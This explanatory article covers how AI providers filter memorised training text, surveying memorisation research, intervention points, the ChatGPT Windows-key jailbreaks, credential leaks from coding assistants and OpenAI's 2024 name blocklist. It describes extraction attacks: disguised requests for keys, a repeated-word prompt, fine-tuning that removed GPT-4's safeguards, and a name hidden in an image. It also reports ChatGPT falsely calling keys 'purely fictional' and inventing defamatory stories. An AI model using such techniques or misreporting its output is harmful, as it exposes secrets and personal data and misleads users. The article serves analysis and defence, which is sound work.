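# How AI providers filter memorised training text, and what they choose to suppress

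## How models come to repeat training text and where a provider can stop it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and its replies sometimes repeat pieces of that text word for word, such as a product key, a stranger's phone number, a function from somebody's code, a verse of a song or several pages of a novel. Providers, the companies that run a model as a product or sell access to it, try to keep some of this material from reaching users. They cannot compare every reply with all the training text, so they have to decide which material to block, how to block it and in which products.

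### From prediction to memorisation

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief defending it against a copyright suit by the Authors Guild and others, describes training step by step. Software takes an excerpt such as "drink red wine with", and the model assigns probabilities to the words that might follow (35% for "chicken", 20% for "beef"). The software compares these with the word that actually follows in the training text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to narrow the gap. After millions of such cycles, the model can write by predicting a word, adding it to the text so far and predicting again. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most measurements of memorisation count tokens.

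Most openings have many plausible continuations, but for some passages, training leaves one far more probable than all the others. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta offers for download, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always took the most probable next token. The model produced verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel. They compare this to a weighted die that lands on three 95% of the time.

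A distribution as lopsided as the one for "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" is information about one particular book, and the model reproduces the book's wording from it. OpenAI writes in its brief that the model does not store any particular excerpt during training, which is right in the sense that the weights contain no file with the passage in it. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build models typically cannot say where a given piece of information sits.

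Models usually repeat training text because it appeared many times in their training data. "The grass is always greener" and the opening of the Gettysburg Address appear in countless documents, and training encodes these sequences much as it encodes a rule of grammar. A model can memorise a paragraph from a copyrighted novel in the same way, through reviews, blog posts and excerpts. OpenAI acknowledges that nothing in the main training run allows a model to distinguish the proverb from the popular copyrighted passage. Whether a passage is free to repeat depends on law and ownership, so someone at the provider has to add that distinction.

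Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the effect in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights and public training data. They fed each model the opening of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. The success rate rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, and it rose steadily with the number of copies of the passage in the data. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. To rule out that larger models are simply better guessers, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text.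 For the training set as a whole, they estimated that the 6-billion-weight model had memorised at least 1%.

Carlini and colleagues studied repetition as it occurs on the web, where a passage may recur because it is simple, famous or boilerplate. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled repetition by inserting book passages, biographies and other texts into training data between 0 and 256 times and training models from scratch. Larger models again needed fewer repeats to memorise a text. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. A model trained on the passages only in the first quarter of its run no longer retained them by the end, but retention was higher than usual when they appeared only in the last quarter. With the number of insertions held equal, popular books were memorised about as much as obscure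 ones, which suggests that fame matters mainly because famous texts are copied more often. Hubble's models are small by commercial standards, so its exact thresholds probably do not apply to a chatbot.

The size effect also has exceptions. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, longer prompts nearly always brought out more memorised text, but the largest mT5 model fell below the trend for size.

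### Memorisation, regurgitation, extraction and retrieval

Lawyers and engineers in this debate have often used "memorise" to mean different things. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) separates these meanings as follows.

- **Memorisation** is a property of the weights. A model has memorised a piece of training text if someone could reconstruct from it, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion.
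- **Regurgitation** is an event. The model's reply contains such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
- **Extraction** is regurgitation on purpose: a user sets out to obtain the copy and succeeds.

Models memorise text during training, and that text can stay in the weights without ever appearing in an output. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google holds scans of every page but shows searchers only snippets, and it permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one page in every ten. The withheld pages correspond to text that a model has memorised but never regurgitates.

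The definitions leave open how close a near-exact copy must be, and the choice changes how many passages count as memorised. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data four times, an 8-billion-weight model's probabilities showed a statistically significant trace of them. A test that required exact reproduction detected a difference only after sixteen insertions.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorised text is in the model rather than the prompt. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over long passages of its articles in ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one might as well sue a toothpick company, since a sufficiently exact instruction for measuring a toothpick would yield the same article. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the measuring instruction would contain all the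 information in the article, whereas ChatGPT continued the articles with text that wasn't in the prompts. No prompt, they argue, can extract a document that left no trace in the model during training. They seem right about where the text is, but their argument doesn't show how often users encounter it by accident.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models and searched the full training data for every output. Prompting a model with the opening of a training document produced between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim text as prompting it with an ordinary sentence. With an ordinary sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. With no prompt, or only a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as under deliberate extraction, or more, in three of four comparisons,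 though most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates. None of the models was a finished chatbot. Barmina and colleagues also warn that a low score does not show that a given document cannot be reproduced.

Retrieved text can look the same on the screen as memorised text, but the product fetches it in a document when the user asks and gives that document to the model to quote from. The text need not be in the model's weights. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, gives the example of CNN's complaint of May 2026 against the search company Perplexity. CNN alleges that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the request to subscribe was still on the page. De-duplicating training data would not prevent this, but a filter that only compares strings would treat retrieved and memorised quotations alike.

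### Points of intervention

A provider can act at six points between collecting the data and showing a reply. Only the early interventions change what the model's weights store; the rest affect which text reaches the user.

**Removing duplicates.** Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. Models they trained on de-duplicated data emitted memorised text a tenth as often. OpenAI says it began de-duplicating in 2019. It later added "fuzzy" matching for near-copies, and then a search for phrases that recur inside otherwise different documents, such as passages that book reviewers often quote. De-duplication makes a model less likely to memorise a passage verbatim, but doesn't rule it out. Carlini and colleagues still found memorisation of passages repeated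 only a few times. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports only slightly less memorisation in the de-duplicated versions of the Pythia models, possibly because those models went through their data one and a half times, which partly undid the de-duplication.

**Training settings.** OpenAI avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has gone through the whole training set, and uses standard techniques to discourage the model from fitting the peculiarities of single examples. The Goldfish loss is a more direct method, and the clearest example of keeping exact wording out of the weights while still learning from the text. It leaves some tokens out of the training calculation, so the model never learns to predict an unbroken passage. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method with 2% of tokens left out. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-weight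 model scored above 0.95 for most test passages on an overlap measure where 1 means identical text. Models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did no worse on other tasks. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes an implementation of the method.

**Refusal training.** After the main training run, the provider trains the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI says that it trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted content, and that internal evaluations showed this to be "enormously successful". However, the memorised text stays in the weights. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely. According to Rijo, the model stopped responding like a chatbot and emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate. According to *Apertus*, the same group later undid GPT-4's safeguards with a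 small amount of further training and recovered thousands of training examples.

**System prompt.** The provider can put instructions in front of every conversation, such as not to reproduce song lyrics. This takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls such mechanisms "generally imprecise", and they depend on the model following the instructions each time.

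**An input filter** checks the request and can reject it before it reaches the model. The filter has to predict the reply from the request, which is easy for "give me chapter one" and hard for an innocent-looking paragraph that happens to open a memorised article. A cap on prompt length is another kind of input filter. Carlini and colleagues suggested one because long prompts bring out much more memorised text, though a cap only hides that text and doesn't remove it from the model.

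An **output filter** is software outside the model that checks the reply and can stop or change it before the user sees it. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. It doesn't have to guess the user's intent, but it needs something to compare the reply with. OpenAI judged it infeasible to check every output against the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so its filter covers a subset, using a compact lookup structure called a Bloom filter.

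A provider can only be certain of removing a text from a finished model by training a new one without it. This is often prohibitively expensive, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models "unlearn", presents suppression as the more pragmatic course. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* observes that even a model that never saw a particular phone number can produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A provider may therefore want an output filter for short strings even after retraining, though a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage of prose this way.

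### Three senses of "selective"

A provider can choose which kinds of content to suppress. It may block product keys but allow software licences, or block song lyrics but allow the Gettysburg Address. Some repetition of training text is plainly desirable. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which ChatGPT has regurgitated and which nobody would want it to withhold. Blocking that list would be overblocking, which means suppressing text without a reason.

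Within one kind of text, a provider can choose whose content to suppress through its blocklist, the list of words, names or passages that a filter looks for. If a model has memorised two novels equally well, the blocklist may include only one of them, just because its publisher complained or the provider's testers happened to try it.

The provider's remaining choice is which products or customers a filter covers. OpenAI offers its models through ChatGPT and through an API for software developers, and a filter on one need not run on the other. Changes made in training remain in the weights wherever the model is run, while system prompts and output filters are part of the service around it. Someone who downloads an open model such as Llama gets only the weights, including any training text they have memorised, and chooses how to run them.

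### What an outsider can learn about a filter

Court filings are the most detailed evidence. OpenAI's brief is good evidence that the company built an output filter, and of the filter's general design, because the opposing side can contest the account. The brief is weaker evidence of how well the filter works, since OpenAI wrote it to win a case and blacked out parts of it. It also covers only older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so it cannot show what runs on OpenAI's current ones.

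Developer documentation describes what a provider says it offers, sometimes including which customers get a filter or can switch it off. Providers rarely have reason to reveal there what is on the filter's list. An error message gives less information, but a reply that breaks off with a dedicated error code shows that software outside the model intervened, whereas a polite refusal could come from refusal training, the system prompt or a filter. The user cannot learn from the code which entry on the list the reply matched, or how that entry got there.

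A tester can find a filter's limits by changing one thing at a time, such as a name, the length of a quotation, or the product that receives the request, and seeing when the behaviour changes. Inferring the cause is harder. If a passage never appears, a filter may have caught it, or the model may never have memorised it. Its absence is weak evidence of a filter unless a comparable passage does appear. Nor does its absence show that the provider removed the text. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that plain prompting and filtering, which delete nothing, can do very well on tests meant to measure unlearning. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a way to detect training data from outside, but states that such evidence alone cannot prove that a provider used a particular text. The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, and some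 providers have withdrawn that option for newer models.

Of these sources, only a court filing backed by usage records shows how often regurgitation reaches ordinary users. Cooper and Grimmelmann noted that the companies held most of the data needed to determine this. OpenAI has since had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs in the copyright litigation.

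## Product keys and passwords

A Windows product key is a code of 25 letters and digits, in five groups of five, that a user enters to install or license Windows. Outsiders can study keys more easily than articles or novels, because a key is short enough to look up and Microsoft publishes some real ones. In June 2023 and again in July 2025, users got ChatGPT to give out Windows keys by disguising the request.

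### The Windows keys of 2023 and 2025

A working key does not have to come from the training data. In April 2023 a YouTuber called Enderman got ChatGPT to write keys for Windows 95. TechRadar covered the experiment in *ChatGPT being fooled into generating old Windows keys illustrates a broader problem*. These keys follow a simple number pattern, so ChatGPT could make up new ones that worked. Boing Boing (2023) noted that later versions of Windows use a more complex method. People assumed that ChatGPT couldn't produce keys for those versions.

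In June a Twitter user called Sid posted Windows 10 Pro keys from ChatGPT, then Windows 11 keys from ChatGPT and from Google's chatbot Bard. Hill, in *ChatGPT, Google Bard Shares Generic Windows 11, Windows 10 Pro Keys*, identified them as keys that Microsoft publishes on its website. The site HotHardware repeated the request for its article *Here's How To Use ChatGPT To Generate Functional Windows 11 Install Keys*, and GPT-3.5 still supplied keys, while GPT-4 only warned about using them.

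The codes ChatGPT gave out were Generic Volume License Keys, which Microsoft publishes for organisations that activate many computers through their own server. The list goes back to Windows Server 2008. A computer with one of these keys looks for the organisation's server, which needs a different key that Microsoft gives only to volume customers. Without the server, the published key installs or upgrades Windows but doesn't activate it, and Microsoft warns that it cannot replace a retail licence. Soch Fact Check therefore rated as false the claim that chatbots could produce valid activation keys for Windows 10 and 11.

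ChatGPT had almost certainly memorised the Windows keys it produced. Even with only 20 possible characters in each position, 25 positions allow about 3 × 10³² different strings, so a model would not produce a published key by chance. Microsoft was already listing setup keys at the time of Windows 8.1, and people have copied such keys across the web for years. That kind of repetition leads to memorisation. A chatbot that can search the web could also have fetched them. ChatGPT's own comments were unreliable, since it told Neowin that its Windows 11 keys were "purely fictional" when all the keys Neowin saw appeared to be the generic ones.

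The 2025 case is harder to assess. Marco Figueroa, who works on 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers to find flaws in AI products, described how a researcher had obtained Windows 10 keys from ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can be fooled into revealing valid Windows serial keys* names the models as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to TechSpot, the training data included Home, Pro and Enterprise keys that often appear on public forums. Windows Central's *ChatGPT falls for another Windows license key scam* also reports that the keys had already appeared on forums and social media.

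Figueroa told *The Register*, a technology news site, that one of the keys was a private one belonging to the bank Wells Fargo. That key would be the only real secret in either case, but Figueroa is the only source for the claim. The claim is compatible with the other reports, since a company's key can end up on a forum without the company's permission. If GPT-4o had memorised the key, somebody must have exposed it before the model was trained. Blocking it in ChatGPT would then make it harder to find, but the bank would still need a new key because the old one would no longer be secret.

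ChatGPT's safeguard covered the whole subject of Windows keys. TechSpot reports that it blocked direct requests, and that ChatGPT later refused the disguised request too, citing ethical guidelines and software licences. The refusal made no exception for keys that Microsoft publishes. OpenAI had apparently changed a safeguard, but it isn't clear from the refusal which one.

Neither TechSpot nor Windows Central quotes a response from OpenAI or Microsoft about the keys or mentions a complaint from Microsoft. Windows Central reports that Microsoft closed a separate loophole in its Copilot chatbot, which had supplied a script for activating Windows 11 without a licence. In *Clever Jailbreak Makes ChatGPT Give Away Pirated Windows Activation Keys*, Tangermann quotes Figueroa's suggestion that the model may have misjudged how sensitive the keys were because they were so familiar. That is a guess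 about how the model works, but it fits the evidence that the keys were common online.

### Blocking a string by its form

Figueroa recommended safeguards that detect deceptive framing. A provider could also ignore the request and check the reply for anything that looks like a key. Programmers write such a rule as a regular expression, a formula that describes the form of a string:

`[A-Z0-9]{5}(-[A-Z0-9]{5}){4}`

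A rule that matches five groups of five capital letters or digits, separated by hyphens, would catch a key in the standard layout however the user had asked for it. The 2025 keys reached the researcher, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't running such a rule on ChatGPT's replies.

The rule applies regardless of what a string is for. It blocks a customer's private key, the key beginning W269N that Microsoft publishes for Windows 11 Pro, and the made-up string ABCDE-12345-FGHIJ-67890-KLMNO. The filter cannot distinguish these cases by examining the string more closely, because only Microsoft's servers can confirm whether it is a live key.

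The formula also misses real keys written with spaces instead of hyphens, in lower case, or across two lines. The provider could extend the rule to cover these layouts, but each addition would block more harmless text. If the filter ignored capitals and removed spaces and hyphens before checking, almost any English sentence would contain a run of 25 matching characters. Requiring a few digits in the run would let most prose through again, but the filter would still block many order numbers and file checksums.

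Refusing by topic works on the meaning of the request, so the layout of the key doesn't matter, but a disguised request can get past it. It also blocks legitimate requests. For example, an administrator who is moving office computers to volume activation needs one of the keys that Microsoft publishes with instructions for entering them. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Windows keys withholds this public information.

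A provider could use a blocklist to suppress private keys while allowing published ones. OpenAI could compile the list from forums, but that list would miss any private key that no one has reported, and only Microsoft has a full record of the keys it has issued. The list would also be worth stealing, so storing hashes of the keys would be safer than storing the keys themselves.

| What the user would receive | Rule on form | Refusal by topic | Blocklist of known keys |
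|---|---|---|---|
| Private key, after a plain request | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it only if listed |
| Private key, after a disguised request | Stops it | May miss it | Stops it only if listed |
| Private key in an unusual layout | Misses it | Stops it if the request is recognisable | Stops it only if listed, and only if the filter standardises layout first |
| Key published by Microsoft | Stops it | Stops it | Lets it through if the provider leaves it off the list |
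| Invented string in the standard layout | Stops it | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Explanation of how activation works | Lets it through | May stop it | Lets it through |

A provider can combine these methods. For Windows keys, a rule that blocks any text in the format of a key, except for a short list of keys Microsoft has published, would probably work better than any of the three methods alone. It would still miss keys written in unusual layouts.

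### Credentials in code

Passwords and access tokens matter more than product keys because they can open someone's account or database. Programmers are supposed to store these credentials separately from their code, but many type them into it ("hard-code" them) and publish the code on GitHub, a site for hosting software. Figueroa warned that a model could learn an API key, a credential that gives a program access to an online service, that someone had uploaded to GitHub by mistake.

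Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, tested whether six coding assistants give out credentials. They took files from GitHub that contained a credential, removed it and asked the assistant to fill the gap, using 900 prompts that covered 18 types of credential. GitHub's own assistant, Copilot, returned 8,127 suggestions in July 2023. About a third of these, 2,702, contained a plausible credential, and Huang and colleagues found 200 of those credentials on GitHub.

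The 200 strings are good evidence of memorisation. The other 2,502 could be made up, or copied from credentials that had since disappeared from public code, and checking their format cannot show which. The two keys that proved valid were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company, so their owner had published them, as with the Windows keys. Programmers often copy published examples, which probably explains the pattern. We can infer less from this result about private credentials, which may appear in only one or two files.

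Credentials that a model memorises can stay dangerous for years. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub every year. In January 2026 it rechecked credentials that had been valid when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). A model trained in 2023 could therefore have memorised a credential that still works today.

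Copilot already had a filter when Huang and colleagues tested it. In February 2023 GitHub announced a system that used language models to spot insecure code, including hard-coded credentials, as Copilot wrote it and replace it with another suggestion (GitHub, 2023). Either the filter missed many credentials or it did not cover the suggestions in the test. Huang and colleagues designed their prompts to bring out credentials, so the counts don't show how often ordinary programmers received one.

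GitHub acknowledged in the same announcement that Copilot can make up new keys and passwords by imitating patterns. It wanted to block those as well, because writing any credential into code is bad practice. Filtering by form therefore suits code better than it suits product keys, since a programmer loses almost nothing when the filter stops an invented password and may be reminded to store the real one somewhere safer.

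Huang and colleagues suggested output filtering as one remedy. In an undated guide to Copilot, GitHub describes such a filter, which cuts off replies containing hard-coded credentials, email addresses or IP addresses. GitHub lists it separately from the optional filter for suggestions that match public code.

### Secret scanning in 2025 and 2026

Coding assistants have since become agents that write whole features and submit them for review, and GitHub now checks the code they produce as well. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (October 2025) describes a scanner that searches the agent's new code for API keys, tokens and other secrets. If it finds one, the agent tries to fix the problem before finishing the pull request, the set of changes that a human then reviews. The check is the same whether the agent memorised the secret, invented it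 or copied it from the customer's own files.

The check is free and on by default. Since March 2026, project administrators have been able to choose which checks run (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). In June, GitHub extended the scanning to other companies' agents working on its site, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub said its automatic checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. That figure combines leaked secrets with other security flaws, so it doesn't show how many credentials the scanner caught.

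Scanners of this type rely largely on the distinctive formats in which many services issue keys. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, and its service-specific detectors, old and new, found 55.4% of that year's secrets. The rest were "generic" secrets that it could not tie to a particular service. Passwords are the hardest to recognise by format because their owners can choose any word. GitHub uses a model to look for secrets that don't match fixed patterns.

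Detection lags for new services because someone has to write a detector for their keys first. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in public code in 2025. It cites them as an example of keys that get past GitHub's Push Protection, a check meant to catch common credentials before they become public.

GitGuardian also compared code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with other public code. It reports that 3.2% of Claude Code's commits (saved sets of changes) leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 by December, about the same as for human programmers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the yearly average of 3.2%, which is higher than any monthly rate. The fall in the second half of the year is more informative, and GitGuardian links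 it to the release of a newer Claude model in September. None of these figures measure memorisation, since an agent may write a live key into the code because the programmer has just given it one. GitGuardian also stresses that the programmer still controls what is committed.

Keys that programmers give to an assistant may also become training data. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a comparison of coding assistants' privacy practices, found that nearly all providers failed to filter secrets out of users' prompts. It also criticised a default setting that lets providers collect users' code to improve their services. If a provider trains a model on that code without removing the keys, the model could memorise them.

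Scanning also depends on which product the programmer uses. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes automatic secret scanning for the cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers. For Copilot CLI, which runs on the programmer's own machine, the card instead describes a permission request before the tool changes a file or runs a command. A password can still get through if the programmer approves a change without noticing that it contains one.

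## Personal names and contact details

Phone numbers and email addresses have recognisable formats, so a filter can look for them without a list. Names are harder to filter. Software can guess that two capitalised words are somebody's name, but a provider has to put a particular person's name on a blocklist to suppress it. OpenAI did this for several people from 2023 on, and ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever one of those names came up. The best-documented complaints from people on the list concerned stories that ChatGPT had invented, so in those cases the filter was suppressing claims that had not come from the training data.

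### Personal details in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the first clear evidence that a large language model can memorise personal details. They picked out 1,800 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-2 that looked like copies of training text and confirmed that 604 were verbatim. Of these, 46 contained people's names, not counting people in the national or international news, and 32 contained contact details such as a phone number or a social media handle. Half of those 32 contained the details of businesses and half those of private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

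The researchers chose the 1,800 outputs from 600,000, so the 604 copies amount to about 0.1% of everything GPT-2 generated for the study. They call this a very loose lower bound because they checked so few of the outputs by hand.

GPT-2 was trained only on public web pages, and anyone could have found the same details with a search engine, but Carlini and colleagues still regard the outputs as a breach of privacy. The person with the fax number had posted their details as the contact for a software project, and GPT-2 repeated them in a different setting. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, so deleting personal details from a page may not stop a model from repeating them. GPT-2 even reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

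Some outputs combined unrelated memorised fragments. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. The murder and the shooting victim's name were both in the training data, but the accusation was not. A filter that compares replies with training text might match both fragments but could not detect that the combination was false.

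In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) checked 15,000 outputs that ChatGPT produced under their repeated-word attack. They found memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of them. The share in ordinary conversations would be far lower.

OpenAI responded by restricting the request that the attack relied on, which closed one route to the memorised details. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that users can no longer ask ChatGPT to repeat text "forever".

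Later research suggests that there are other ways to extract memorised data. Rijo describes a draft expert report for the Council of Europe that cites a study in which certain trigger words made models emit up to 164 times as much memorised data as a neutral prompt. Extracting email signatures cost about $200. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) is about whether attacks that recover personal details carry over from one language to another. Like the ChatGPT figure, these results come from deliberate attacks.

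A provider could block contact details by their format, as GitHub does with email addresses in Copilot. But such a rule can't distinguish public details, such as a plumber's business number, from private ones, such as somebody's home number. On the GPT-2 sample, it would have blocked as many outputs with business details as with private ones.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024 Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), when people asked who David Mayer was, the chatbot began an answer, deleted it and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The news site 404 Media got the same error for the American law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and found that it ended the chat. Users soon reported the error for the Australian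 mayor Brian Hood, the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza and David Faber, a presenter on the business channel CNBC.

The error suggests an output filter, because it stopped ChatGPT partway through its reply. 404 Media reports that the error also appeared when a user typed the letters of Mayer's name in reverse order and asked ChatGPT to read them from right to left. The request did not contain the name, so the filter must have detected it in the reply. Ars Technica reports that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API or in the Playground, its test site for developers. The models could evidently write the names, and OpenAI had applied the filter only to ChatGPT.

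The people involved had very different histories with OpenAI. The table includes Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host whose name ChatGPT did not block.

| Name | Known complaint or request | ChatGPT's response in early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he was guilty of bribery | Error |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote publicly about a false claim of sexual harassment, but did not sue | Error |
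| Guido Scorza | Explained online how to request deletion of personal data from ChatGPT | Error |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None; says he never asked for a block | Error |
| David Faber | None known | Error |
| David Mayer | None known, and several people share the name | Error at first, then normal replies |
| Mark Walters | Sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 | Normal replies |

Hood's case is probably the oldest. ChatGPT had told users that he had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. According to his lawyers, Hood worked there, reported the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, recalls that about a month after Hood threatened to sue, a reader of the blog noticed that his name broke ChatGPT.

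Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled it in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, write that Hood did sue and apparently dropped the case in February 2024. Either way, Hood had objected to particular false statements, but OpenAI's filter stopped ChatGPT from saying anything about him by name.

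Turley gives his own account in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT generated a claim that someone had accused him of harassment on a trip to Alaska with law students, while he taught at Georgetown. He had never taught there, the trip never took place, and the *Washington Post* article cited in the output did not exist. Turley says that OpenAI never contacted him and that his name produced an error for more than a year.

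OpenAI has said little about the list. It first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The wording suggests that software could add names to the list, or at least propose them, without a lawyer's involvement or a complaint in each case.

No one outside OpenAI has established which David Mayer, if any, was connected to the tool's error. *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald, describes a theatre professor in Manchester whose name a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used as an alias. This disrupted the professor's travel and finances until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the error had anything to do with him. Another candidate, David Mayer de Rothschild, said he had not asked for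 his name to be removed.

Journalists disagreed about how much this evidence proves. Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had probably added the other names after complaints about false statements. Techdirt called this speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. A company that refuses to discuss individual cases would stay silent whether or not he was right, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence for his conclusion.

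Complaints would explain the cases of Hood, Turley and Scorza, and the law gives a provider a reason to act on complaints. Binns and Edwards describe an English appeal ruling that Google could become the publisher of a libel on its hosting service once someone had notified it, even though the service was automated. When they wrote, no court in Britain, the United States or the EU had applied such reasoning directly to a language model. If one did, OpenAI would face more legal risk from an error that someone had reported than from one that nobody had noticed. But complaints cannot explain every case, because Walters sued and stayed off the list, while Zittrain was on it without having asked.

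OpenAI unblocked only Mayer's name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported on 4 December 2024 that the other five names still caused errors. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that accuses ChatGPT of political bias, reported in April 2025 that Turley's name was still blocked. It is unclear whether any of the five is still blocked in late 2026.

### Why a name filter is blunt

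The name is the easiest thing to block because a false story has no fixed wording. ChatGPT could falsely accuse Jonathan Turley of harassment in thousands of different sentences. A list of forbidden sentences would miss almost all of them, but nearly every one would contain his name. A rule that stops any reply containing "Jonathan Turley" is simple to apply and works on claims that OpenAI has never seen. A filter built from training text would not catch the accusation, because nobody had written it before ChatGPT did.

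The same rule also blocks every true sentence about Turley. Brian Hood exposed corruption, but a voter who had heard the false bribery story and asked ChatGPT about him by name would have received an error message instead of the correction. A student could not have used ChatGPT to summarise Zittrain's work on internet governance. Turley asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent for one.

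Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist and co-author of the paper on reputation, told The Wall Street Journal that developers need a way to distinguish people with the same name. Models also have trouble doing this. Binns and Edwards mention a lawsuit by Jeffrey Battle, an aerospace expert, after a chatbot attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist of the same name. Blocking "Jeffrey Battle" would have ended the libel but also hidden accurate information about both men.

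A provider could narrow the rule to block "Brian Hood" only when "bribery" or "prison" appears nearby, which would let through a question about his work as mayor. But an accurate account of the case also has to mention bribery, so the narrower rule would still block the fact that he was the whistleblower. To tell a true account from a false one, the filter would have to work out what role each person played. That would require a language model of its own, which could also make mistakes.

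Strangers can exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid Mayer's name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture, and a user might not have understood why. Ars Technica points out that website owners could also add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

The filter can also miss what it is meant to catch. Developers who used the API still received the names, along with any false stories attached to them. A reply that referred to Hood only as "the mayor who took bribes at the banknote printer" would get through because it contains nothing on the list. Binns and Edwards expect filters on names in prompts or replies to fail some of the time, and doubt that OpenAI could guarantee that a libel never recurs.

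A name filter makes more sense for somebody who isn't a public figure and has an unusual name. Few people would have a legitimate question about that person, and the filter would affect few others with the same name. Most of the names that users discovered in 2024 belonged to public figures, including two well-known professors, a television presenter and an elected official. That may just be because users try famous names first. If OpenAI had also blocked the names of private individuals, hardly anyone would have noticed.

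### Correction, erasure and OpenAI's choice to block

People in Europe can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, to object to what a chatbot writes about them. The law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It also gives people the right to have wrong data corrected (the right to rectification) and to have data deleted on certain grounds (the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten). The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information.

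More than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe also have data-protection laws, according to Binns and Edwards. They consider data-protection rights more promising than libel law, which mainly offers damages for a false statement and does little to prevent the next one. However, they say researchers are still working out whether a provider can comply with a data-protection request for a language model.

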